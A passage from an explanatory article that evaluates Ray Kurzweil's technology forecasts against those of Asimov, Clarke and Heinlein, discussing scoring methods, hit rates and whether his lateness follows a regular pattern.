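Scores also depend on which predictions a forecaster chooses to make. Anyone can raise their score by adding safe predictions, while someone who makes only bold ones will score low but may still be more informative. Luu noticed that the few Kurzweil predictions he marked correct were mostly safe, such as the prediction that no worldwide economic collapse would occur, and he saw no sign that the bold ones were those that came true.

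The percentages for 2019 pool every rating by every volunteer, and this method is open to dispute. Luu preferred to average the ratings of each statement first, and found that only 3 of the 105 statements then came out closest to "true". But averaging also leaves only 32 closest to "false", or 30 per cent instead of 52. It pulls every disputed statement towards the middle, which makes Kurzweil look less often right and less often completely wrong.

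### Compared with other forecasters

A score of 42 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how other people would have scored. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), by Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, provides a comparison. Karnofsky commissioned the company Arb Research to examine the non-fiction of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He picked them because they were famous for their stories, not for having been right. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and scored predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead.

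| | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Correct, leaving out ambiguous | Correct, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky used the higher percentages. Luu objected that the ambiguous category includes near misses, which he would count as misses, and the last column counts the whole category as misses. Arb also rated how hard each prediction was to make. On the hard ones, Asimov scored 48 per cent and Clarke 58, so their successes were not all easy predictions. Heinlein got only one of his 17 hard predictions right.

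Karnofsky rated Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine". He also cited an earlier assessment of *The Year 2000*, a book of forecasts by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which found about 45 per cent of them accurate. He had a reason to be lenient, because he wanted to show that people should take long-range forecasts about AI seriously. Luu accused him of rounding every doubtful figure upwards. Even so, outsiders who give credit for nearly correct forecasts have repeatedly found hit rates of 30 to 50 per cent. Kurzweil's ten-year forecasts fall within that range and his twenty-year forecasts fall below it, but the science fiction writers were looking at least thirty years ahead.

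Luu reviewed other professional futurists, and none of those he could score got more than 10 per cent. He had more praise for people who knew one field in detail. Steve Yegge, a programmer, wrote nine predictions about software in 2004, and Luu gave him credit for four and a half. But most of those predictions were for the next five to ten years, and Luu had chosen Yegge because he remembered him as accurate, so the comparison favours specialists.

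Automated scoring may eventually settle some of this. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model find and score the predictions in one newspaper article by Asimov. The model found ten of Arb's fourteen and gave seven of those ten the same score as Arb did. Deciding what counts as a prediction is evidently hard for models as well as people, since an older model found anywhere from 6 to 17 when asked repeatedly about the same article.

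### Which technologies they forecast best

Nobody has published separate scores for the three technologies, and the lists are a poor basis for doing so. Kurzweil marked 9 of his 11 forecasts about medicine correct and the other 2 partially correct. But most of them concerned computers in medicine, such as digital records, remote consultations and simulators for training surgeons, so they are little evidence of whether he could forecast genetics.

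He predicted that by 2009 researchers would have demonstrated autonomous molecular machines with onboard computers, though nobody would yet consider them practical. He called this partially correct, citing chips with features as small as about 30 nanometres. Such chips are nanotechnology only in the broad sense and are not autonomous machines, so a stricter judge would have marked the forecast wrong.

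The reader who gave Kurzweil credit for neural networks thought he had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but had done much better on software. Speech recognition, live captions and translation apps became good enough for everyday use only shortly before 2020, and the methods available in 1999 gave little reason to expect them. Carbon nanotubes, however, had not replaced silicon in chips. Kurzweil did worst on virtual reality, the subject of all five statements for 2019 that the volunteers unanimously called false. One of these was that people would often prefer virtual sex to physical sex.

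Arb's figures similarly show that all three science fiction writers did better at predicting what technology would be able to do than they did overall. On these predictions, Asimov scored 73 per cent, Clarke 51 and Heinlein 41. *Futurism’s Track Record* covers a wider range of past forecasts and also finds that futurists were far more accurate about what would be feasible than about when it would come.

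If lateness is the main problem, it might be regular enough to correct. Some of Armstrong's readers suggested that Kurzweil's picture of 2009 was a good description of 2019. That would fit either a constant ten-year delay or everything taking twice as long as he predicted. His date of 2029 for human-level AI also goes back to the 1999 book, so a ten-year delay would move it to 2039 and a doubling would move it to 2059. The experts and superforecasters polled in 2026 gave dates between the two for a similar milestone. But a single correction for every field is hard to justify, because his software forecasts ran closer to schedule than the rest and medical nanobots show no sign of arriving.
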